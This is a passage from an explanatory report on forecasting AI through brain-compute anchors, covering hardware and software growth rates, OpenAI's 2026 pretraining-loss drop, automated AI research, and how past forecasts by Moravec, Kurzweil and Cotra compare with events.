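Estimates of b are speculative. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years. They then suppose that a future language model trained with 10^29 FLOP matches a human, which would make it 100,000 times less efficient. But that figure concerns learning, and it depends on an assumption about how much compute a human-level model needs, which is what a forecaster wants to find out.

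For running a model, b depends on the task. Beam writes code using about 1/2,000 of 10^16 FLOP/s, so b is far below 1 for the coding it can do. For a task that no program of the reference year could perform at any speed, b has no finite value. A single value for everything the brain does would have to average over both kinds of task.

The parity date depends heavily on which year's software is the baseline. Suppose that 1,000 dollars bought 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s at the end of 2025 and that software improves threefold a year. With 2025 software as the baseline, that hardware provides 9 × 10^13 effective FLOP/s, and 1,000 dollars would buy the target of 10^16 about three years later. If the baseline is 2020 software instead, the same hardware running the same programs provides 3^5 = 243 times as many effective FLOP/s, about 2 × 10^16, and 1,000 dollars was already enough to reach the target in mid-2025.

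A date based on hardware alone avoids the problem. It marks when a machine will be fast enough if someone supplies the right software. A date that includes software gains marks when the machine will do what 10^16 FLOP/s could have done with the software of the reference year. In the calculations below, the reference year is the year of the starting measurement.

### Three machines

For a target of 10^16 FLOP/s and arithmetic at 16-bit precision, the crossing-time formula gives very different answers for the three machines.

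| Machine | Present level, peak FLOP/s | Hardware alone | Software factor of 3 | Software factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 4 × 10^15 (late 2026) | 2.0 years | 7 months | 4 months |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 × 10^21 (late 2026) | passed | passed | passed |
| 1,000 dollars of chips | 9 × 10^13 (end of 2025) | 11.9 years | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |

To match the brain's throughput, a single GPU has to be 2.5 times faster than Rubin. If chip speed keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, that will take until around the end of 2028. New chips come out in generations, so the first to reach parity will realistically be one of the next few models.

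The gap is so small that the growth rate has little effect on the date. Growth of 36% a year, Epoch AI's older estimate, gives a wait of 3.0 years, and the 64% a year between recent NVIDIA chips gives 1.9 years. The precision of the arithmetic matters more, because NVIDIA rates the same chip at 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. If 8 bits are enough, as Carlsmith guesses for synapses, the chip has already passed the target. The share of peak speed that the chip achieves matters about as much as precision, since at 40% of its 16-bit peak the wait doubles to 3.9 years.

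Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has about 150,000 times the target throughput. At the record data centre's recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the formula gives a crossing ten years ago, in 2016. At the leading AI supercomputers' slower rate of 2.5 times a year, it gives 2013. Both dates are extrapolations, because the growth rates come from records that start later.

No plausible error in the estimate of the brain's throughput would change the result. Even with a target of 10^17 FLOP/s and chips running at 40% of their peak, the site has 6,000 times the required throughput. At peak speed, it would take about 11 minutes to perform the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra estimates for a lifetime of learning.

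The choice of what the machine has to match needs more care than any other input. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the brain down to the chemistry of metabolism would take 10^25 FLOP/s, about 6,700 times what Colossus 2 can deliver. If the computing power of the largest site grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would reach that level in 7.4 years. At a factor of 2.2 a year, the rate that construction plans suggest, it would take 11 years. Both figures assume that arithmetic is the bottleneck, but memory and communication may well limit such a simulation first.

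**A budget of 1,000 dollars.** This case needs a conversion. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second at the end of 2025. Dividing by 16 gives the speed at 16-bit precision:

1.4 × 10^12 / 16 = 8.75 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

So 1,000 dollars bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is probably a little high. NVIDIA's GB300 made up more than half of the spending in that quarter, and dividing by 16 probably counts some of its 4-bit speed as 16-bit speed. Starting from the GB200's 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s instead delays parity from hardware growth alone by about half a year. The 1,000 dollars is also only a share of a much larger purchase, since nobody sells a current data-centre chip at that price.

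The machine starts at 9 × 10^13 and has to become about 114 times faster, which is 2.06 orders of magnitude (OOM). Price-performance grows by 0.17 OOM a year, so hardware alone reaches the target in late 2037. If software efficiency also triples each year, it adds 0.48 OOM a year and moves the date to early 2029. If it instead grows tenfold each year, the date is autumn 2027.

Counting only hardware growth, the parity date for 1,000 dollars of hardware is nine years later than the date for one chip, mostly because of the chip's price. An H100 costs 26,000 dollars, and with performance per dollar growing 49% a year, the price of the same performance takes about eight years to fall to 1,000 dollars.

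### How much each input changes the date

The following table changes one input at a time for the 1,000-dollar machine. All waits are in years from the end of 2025.

| Change | Hardware alone | Software factor of 3 | Software factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: target 10^16, hardware growth 1.49 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Target of 10^13 | passed | passed | passed |
| Target of 10^15 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
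| Target of 10^17 | 17.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Hardware growth of 1.3 a year | 18.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Hardware growth of 1.66 a year | 9.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit numbers | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Chips at 40% of peak speed | 14.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Other costs equal to the price of the chips | 13.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Reference algorithm 100 times as wasteful as the brain | does not apply | 6.2 | 3.5 |

With hardware growth alone, the parity date depends most on the compute target. Raising the target from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s delays parity by 23 years, from 2020 to 2043. The growth rate has the next largest effect, and lowering it from a factor of 1.66 to 1.3 a year adds almost nine years, because the machine's compute still has to grow by two OOM.

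With a software factor of 3, the same range of targets spans only about six years, and with a factor of 10, about three and a half. Each OOM takes less time to cross, so an error in the target shifts the parity date by less, even though the brain is no better understood. Hardware growth also matters less, since it supplies only about a quarter of the combined rate at a software factor of 3.

The software factor becomes a major source of error instead. The ends of Tadepalli's range, 1.5-fold and 7.5-fold gains a year, give waits of 5.9 and 2.0 years. If running efficiency improved each year by only the square root of a threefold training gain, the wait would be five years. The efficiency of the reference algorithm matters at least as much as the growth rate, and the evidence for it is much weaker. A forecaster who includes software should settle the target and the reference algorithm together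 before refining any growth rate.

Using Roodman's 13-fold fall in prices as the software factor would give a wait of 1.6 years, but this counts cheaper chips twice, because the fall in prices already includes them. Using the same fall without a separate hardware trend gives 1.8 years. That figure assumes that profit margins keep shrinking as they have since 2023, but shrinking margins would lower the price of an answer without making a 1,000-dollar machine faster.

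## Judging whether the growth rates will hold

These dates all depend on hardware and software each continuing to improve by a constant factor every year. A forecaster can test that assumption against past data, but whether it will hold depends on what drives the growth, which differs between hardware and software.

### Testing for a constant rate

A quantity that grows by a constant factor follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Almost any short series looks fairly straight, so a good fit proves little. It is better to ask whether a straight line predicts later data more accurately than a curve does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures of AI capability, and the same steps work for FLOP/s or efficiency:

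1. Take the logarithm of the quantity, unless its scale is already logarithmic.
2. Fit several curves to the early data only. Epoch AI used eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.
3. Measure how far each curve misses the data from the next six months.
4. Add one more observation to the early data and repeat.
5. Drop observations to see whether a different curve would win.

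On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could tell that progress had sped up but could not determine the new rate. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

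Performance per dollar, for example, would fail this test. Almost all of its recent growth came in one step, so a line fitted to the earlier data would have missed it. For hardware, a rate averaged over several chip generations is safer than one from the latest three years.

### Limits on hardware growth

Spending has the clearest limit, because it can't outgrow the economy. Buyers spent 60 billion dollars on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 240 billion a year, and their spending was growing 1.8-fold a year. At that pace it would reach 4.5 trillion dollars a year by late 2030 and 86 trillion by late 2035. The world economy now produces roughly 120 trillion a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow within a decade, and probably much sooner unless revenue from AI grows about as fast.

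Individual developers will reach a limit earlier, because their spending is growing faster than total spending. A company that started with a tenth of the world's supply would need all of it after 4.5 years at OpenAI's growth rate of threefold a year, or after 2.9 years at Anthropic's rate of fourfold.

Electricity supply limits the size of the largest site. At 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, matching the capacity of Colossus 2 would take about 0.94 gigawatts. Suppose chips' performance per watt grows 1.5-fold a year, about as fast as their performance per dollar. If the largest site's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the site would need 48 gigawatts after five years, more than twice the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam, the largest power station in the world. At 2.2-fold a year, the pace that construction plans suggest, it would need about 6 gigawatts, so the slower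 rate is much easier to believe over five years.

Construction time makes the near future easier to forecast, since the sites that will set records in the next year or so are already being planned or built. The 2.2-fold rate comes from such plans. It may be too low, because companies don't announce every site in advance. The plans also don't cover the 2030s.

Memory could slow growth even if every trend continues. A dollar buys about 41% more 16-bit FLOP/s each year but only 9% more memory capacity. Suppose that memory makes up 30% of a machine's cost and arithmetic hardware the rest, and that the machine's job needs both in fixed proportion. Performance per dollar would grow by 26% a year for the first five years but only 17% a year for the next five, because by then memory would make up most of the cost. A shortage of memory chips would slow growth further.

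### If investment stops rising

If buyers stopped increasing their yearly spending on chips but kept replacing old ones, total computing power would still grow, because the same money would buy more computing power each year. If chips last five years and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, annual growth in the world's stock of computing power would fall from 2.7-fold to 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending, then to 1.7-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold in the next three years. After that, the stock would grow only as fast as performance per dollar.

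Software gains would continue too, though perhaps more slowly. The next table uses the yearly factors from Genewein and colleagues (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms). For simplicity, the investment factor drops to 1 all at once.

| Case | Growth per year after year three | Effective compute after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25 | 3 × 10^10 times today's |
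| Investment stops rising after three years | 4.5 | 5 × 10^7 times |
| The same, and algorithmic gains slow to 1.9 a year | 2.9 | 2 × 10^6 times |

Flat investment lowers the projection by almost three orders of magnitude over the decade, and slower algorithmic progress lowers it by another 1.4 orders of magnitude. The factor of 1.9 is Forethought's estimate for training runs that stay the same size, so it is somewhat pessimistic here.

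Price-performance might slow as well, because chip makers pay for each new design out of their sales.

### Returns to research effort

Software has no equivalent of a power station that limits its growth. Its pace depends on how much research people do and how hard the next improvement is to find. Economists who study growth often use a formula like this one:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many workers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments must wait for the results of others.

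The formula implies that efficiency grows at a constant rate only if research effort keeps rising. With β at 0.5 and constant effort, the growth rate falls to a tenth of its starting value once efficiency has improved 100-fold. The growth of the past decade came while AI companies were hiring quickly and buying far more compute for experiments. A forecast that extends the trend therefore assumes that research effort will keep rising.

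If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would let twice as many of them run. Research input R would then grow in proportion to efficiency A, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%. If λ is only 0.4, every doubling lowers it by 7%. So λ, which measures how well research divides among many workers, can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

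Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He was responding to a METR report on how much AI now contributes to AI research. The first step now seems much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.

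Davidson is less sure about the second step, since research also needs compute for experiments. AI labour has already made research about twice as fast, even though compute did not grow any faster, which is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute cancels out any gain in labour. But compute could still become the bottleneck later, and methods that work only in large training runs would be hard to find without larger runs. He concludes that progress could speed up or slow down after full automation.

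Even without a runaway loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. This would change a projection a lot, because the speedup multiplies the exponent. If efficiency now grows threefold a year, it would grow 9-fold a year at twice the pace and 27-fold at three times the pace.

Better data has been a large part of past gains, and its future is just as uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which experimentally compared recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, points out that nobody is producing another internet and that developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so far. If text written by models can't extend the supply, this source of progress will stall. But AI systems could test which data works best on their own, so automation might speed up that work.

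### How much research AI does now

By OpenAI's estimates, its agents improved rapidly in 2026 from a modest base. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

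These percentages don't translate directly into faster research. Suppose agents instantly finished 46% of the work on a project and people did the rest at their old speed. The project would take 54% as long, a speedup of 1.85 times. For a tenfold speedup, agents would have to do 90% of the work. The real gain is smaller than these figures because people have to check the results and redo the failures.

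OpenAI makes a similar point in *Research acceleration* (2026). In September, the company announced there that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" and was working towards an automated researcher by March 2028, but it warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably be slower than its measures of agent use suggest. Compute could be one bottleneck, because agents and experiments use the same chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents cost up to 23,000 dollars a day.

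Forecasters could estimate the effect better if they knew how much of the research AI does and how companies divide their compute between experiments and other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing both.

### The drop in pretraining loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides the most striking recent sign of faster software progress. It reports the pretraining losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. Pachocki argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety limits.

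A model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

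*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Other reasonable ways of drawing the lines give a speedup of 4 to 10 times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

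The progress behind the early line was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In between, the larger GPT-4.5 reached 0.876. So the series doesn't follow OpenAI's best result at each date, and it mixes models of different sizes.

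### Turning loss into efficiency

A fall in loss is not an efficiency gain, because a model trained with more compute also has a lower loss. The scaling law used earlier gives the conversion. If U is the loss that no model can avoid and s is the slope of the scaling law, then going from a loss of L1 to a loss of L2 takes this much more effective compute:

((L1 − U) / (L2 − U))^(1/s)

Dividing that ratio by the growth in physical training compute gives the efficiency gain. The calculation needs each model's training compute, as well as U and s measured on this sample of code with one fixed training method. OpenAI's chart has release dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka says he would still love to see the same plot against training FLOP.

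Without those numbers, the result could be almost anything. The table below converts a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 using the slope of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers on web text.

| Unavoidable loss U | Growth in effective compute | Efficiency gain if physical compute tripled | Efficiency gain if it grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
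| 0.5 | 103 | 34 | 10 |

The 0.6 in the top row would mean that OpenAI's software got worse, which is hard to believe, so at least that combination is probably wrong. The slope matters even more than U. Halving the slope would square every number in the second column, so 17 would become about 300.

When effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by a constant factor, so the loss falls by less each year and its chart flattens. With the unavoidable loss U at 0.3, for example, the first tenfold increase from a loss of 0.90 lowers it by 0.116, and the next lowers it by 0.093. Growth in effective compute would have to speed up to keep the loss falling in a straight line, which makes the steeper fall of 2026 more surprising.

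But the estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. Over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, with U between 0.3 and 0.5, the fall implies that effective compute grew 2.4 to 4 times a year on average, or 5.7 to 16 times if the slope is halved. The usual trends, fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, multiply to 15. So the fast progress of 2026 may only have brought OpenAI's pretraining back towards the trend after a long stall.

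### Why the loss fell faster

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) treats a similar explanation as the default that other explanations must improve on. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's arrival fits METR's break in February. Once OpenAI had solved its scaling problems, it could apply a backlog of ordinary human research and use computing power it had already built up. GPT-6.2 came about five to six months after Spud, which was enough time for another large training run, since outside estimates put the biggest runs at three to four months.

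A larger training run would lower the loss even without new ideas, as happened on a smaller scale with GPT-4.5 in 2025. Part of the fall would then come from growth in hardware and investment, and a forecaster who credited all of it to algorithms would count that part twice. Separating the two effects requires knowing each model's training compute.

The measurement may exaggerate the break. GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even when the model is no worse. That could make the trend after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. The new tokenizer can't explain a sudden fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects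 that the shape of the curve is an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI may also have put more code into its training data, which would help a model predict code more than other text.

Finally, AI agents may have sped up the research. They could well have contributed to the later models of 2026, but they are less likely to have caused the break. Most of the work behind a model from early 2026 took place in 2025, and even in March OpenAI's agents failed at about three quarters of tasks that take a person two to four hours.

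Anthropic's data offer a partial check, because a general improvement in AI-assisted research should show up at both companies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling before then. OpenAI, whose loss had stalled, therefore has the sharper break, as the backlog explanation would predict. But because Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up slightly, a shared cause may also have contributed. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

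The next models should help decide between these explanations. If OpenAI was mainly working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fall should continue or get steeper. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five to six months at the 2026 rate, but in about three years at the old one. Even if OpenAI got there quickly, the result would be hard to interpret if it had used a much larger training run.

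For now, the loss data are a reason to give more weight to the upper half of the earlier range for algorithmic gains, a factor of 2 to 10 per year. They don't justify multiplying the central estimate by seven, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the fall came from algorithms.

### Why loss and capability disagree

Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) and a similar index from METR show no matching break in early 2026. One reason is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything developers do afterwards, including, as Kaplan points out, reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. The table gives some of his examples, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on the AECI capability index.

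| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal to the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of that gain. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3.

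Kaplan also has reservations about using loss as a limit on AI development. Developers can change a model's loss by training it differently or changing the format of the test, and a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The first problem also affects forecasters, since a trend in loss is useful only if loss means the same thing from one model to the next.

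Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress pretraining loss does not capture. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring loss on code or on web text gave similar results. Roughly half of recent progress in open models therefore came from outside pretraining, though the share may be different for the leading closed models.

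On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested why progress on the capability indices didn't speed up along with progress on the loss. According to Techkoll, they propose that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Models can write at length on both ECI and METR's index, so they can score higher by improving at either. OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time. If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of long answers and those of 2026 more from better prediction, the index could rise steadily while the loss stood still and then fell. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its full reports.

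In a late 2026 comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that each company's progress on ECI has roughly doubled in speed only once. OpenAI's sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI-assisted research were behind the later change, OpenAI might have been expected to speed up a second time. It looks more as if Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. This would explain the changes in the capability indices without AI-assisted research, but not the fall in pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning leaves almost unchanged.

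## Past brain-based forecasts checked against events

Forecasters have been predicting when computers will match the brain's computing power since the 1970s, and many of the predicted dates have now arrived. Each forecast combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with a hardware trend, then had to infer human-level AI from a fast enough machine. Some of these steps have matched events much better than others.

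### Moravec's moving target

In the early 1970s Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second, a million times faster than the computers AI researchers were using. As he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, people thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were already fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In 1974 Moravec estimated that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million small processors in about ten years. No such project was started, and by the end of the 1970s he expected a fast enough supercomputer in about 20 years.

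That forecast held. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) reports that the fastest experimental supercomputers performed a few times 10^12 instructions per second by 1998. But he had raised the target to 10^13 in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and to 10^14 in 1998. He had also begun basing his forecast on cheap machines instead of supercomputers, because he doubted that anyone would use a 20-million-dollar computer to do what a person could do.

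| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | About 2000 | Reached by 1998 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 10-million-dollar supercomputer | Before 2010 | Reached by 2004, for about 6 million dollars |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 1,000-dollar computer | 2020s | Roughly reached, counting graphics chips |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 4,000-dollar computer | 2019 | Over 300 times too slow |
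| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 1,000-dollar computer | About 2023 | About 170 to 290 times too slow |

Moravec's 1998 forecast is the most impressive. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in 2022 for 1,599 dollars, or about 900 in 1998 dollars. Its rated speed is 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. But Moravec was counting instructions on general-purpose computers. An ordinary desktop processor performs only a few hundred billion per second, so on a strict reading the forecast is still far from coming true. Graphics chips are a reasonable substitute because they are good at edge and motion detection, the tasks he based his estimate on.

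Moravec also expected memory to keep pace with speed, at about one byte for each instruction per second, as it had throughout the history of computing. A brain-scale machine would then have 10^14 bytes. The RTX 4090 has 2.4 × 10^10 bytes, about 4,000 times less, so this part of the forecast failed badly. The shortfall matters for anyone who wants to simulate a brain.

His growth rate was also too high. He thought computers were doubling in performance every 12 months by the late 1990s. When Grace (2015) checked his curve for AI Impacts, a billion FLOP/s cost about three dollars, compared with roughly one dollar on the curve. The forecast was still correct because its target was low and any date within a decade counted as correct.

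To support the target, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his brain estimate, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Better software soon undermined the comparison. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining about 8 million positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Chess had not become easier for people, so the one-thirtieth figure reflected the efficiency of 1997 chess programs more than the computing power of the brain.

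Moravec was more accurate about how the software would be developed. He expected large computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to process big training sets and distil the results into programs for smaller machines. Developers now do much the same with language models, though the largest training clusters are far more than 1,000 times as powerful as the machines that run the models.

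### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil set a higher target and expected to reach it sooner. He predicted that 4,000 dollars would buy 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) converts that budget to about 6,000 dollars in 2019 money and compares the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro, which reached 11 trillion FLOP/s and cost more than 10,000 dollars. A data-centre chip is a fairer test, and Carlsmith's report puts a V100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s for 10,000 dollars. At that price, 6,000 dollars bought about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 330 times less than Kurzweil expected. If price-performance keeps growing at 49% a year, the same budget will buy 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s around 2034, 15 years late.

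The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the formula behind the later forecast. For 1,000 dollars of computing it is

calculations per second = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023 this gives 10^16. The year is in an exponent inside another exponent, so the growth rate also increases over time. Kurzweil reasoned that computing power helps engineers learn how to build better computers, and that the resources they work with also grow exponentially. He saw support for this in the past century, when the doubling time fell from three years to one.

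The doubling time then stopped falling. Under the formula, performance per dollar doubles about once a year from 2005 to 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, 1,000 dollars bought about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits in early 2023, or 5.8 × 10^13 if the dollars are 2005 dollars. Reaching that level from the formula's value for 2005 requires growth of 0.17 OOM a year, the same as the recent measured rate. The resources grew enormously, as Kurzweil expected, but they didn't make performance per dollar grow faster.

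Published lists of Kurzweil's predicted dates also differ. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* reports his predictions that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 and that computers would simulate the entire brain by 2025, neither of which happened.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's argument that the software, which he knew was needed as well as hardware, would come from reverse-engineering the brain. He noted that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and expected working models to follow closely. He therefore predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) by 2029. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of this work with the pace of hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

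The software did arrive, but it came from language models trained on text, not from brain scans. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has therefore held up better than the hardware forecast behind it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that around 2000 both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, for the late 2020s. In 2029, 1,000 dollars will buy about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, one twenty-fifth of what Kurzweil thought necessary. If AGI arrives that year, he will have been right about the date partly because companies spent billions of dollars on a machine instead of a thousand.

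### Bio Anchors: from a brain to a training run

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative model, one that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. According to Epoch AI, her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, summarized the report in *Forecasting Transformative AI* and called it the most informative forecast he knew of.

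The calculation still begins with a brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from about 10^15 FLOP/s and adds one OOM because she judged the neural networks of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. This gives 10^16 FLOP/s to run the model at human speed. She then works out the training compute:

1. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP with each parameter every time it runs, and a model at human speed might run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Dividing 10^16 by about 30 FLOP per parameter per second gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.
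2. Larger models need more training examples. In one worked case, Cotra puts the number at 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, that comes to about 6 × 10^14 examples.
3. Each example lasts for the "effective horizon", which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well.
4. Multiplying the number of examples by the horizon in seconds and by 10^16 FLOP/s gives the training compute.

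Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. People learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do, and she suspected that evolution had produced this ability through selection over whole generations. If so, training a model to learn as efficiently might take examples lasting months or years, whereas predicting the next word gives feedback at once. She also gave reasons why such long examples might not be needed, including that skills learned on short tasks could carry over to long ones.

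With a horizon of 32 seconds, the central values above give 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Her own medians, which come from ranges of inputs, are somewhat lower. Besides three versions of this calculation, she tried three other anchors:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27, later raised to 10^28 |
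| Short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10^38 |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since neurons first appeared | 10^41 |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra added three orders of magnitude to the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime because models needed far more experience than a person. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. She also lowered the probability of small compute totals, since companies could already afford them and had not built anything transformative.

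For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 10^21 animals alive at any time by 10^4 FLOP/s each, based on a tiny worm's nervous system, and then by 10^16 seconds. She trusted both anchors less than the three horizon-based ones.

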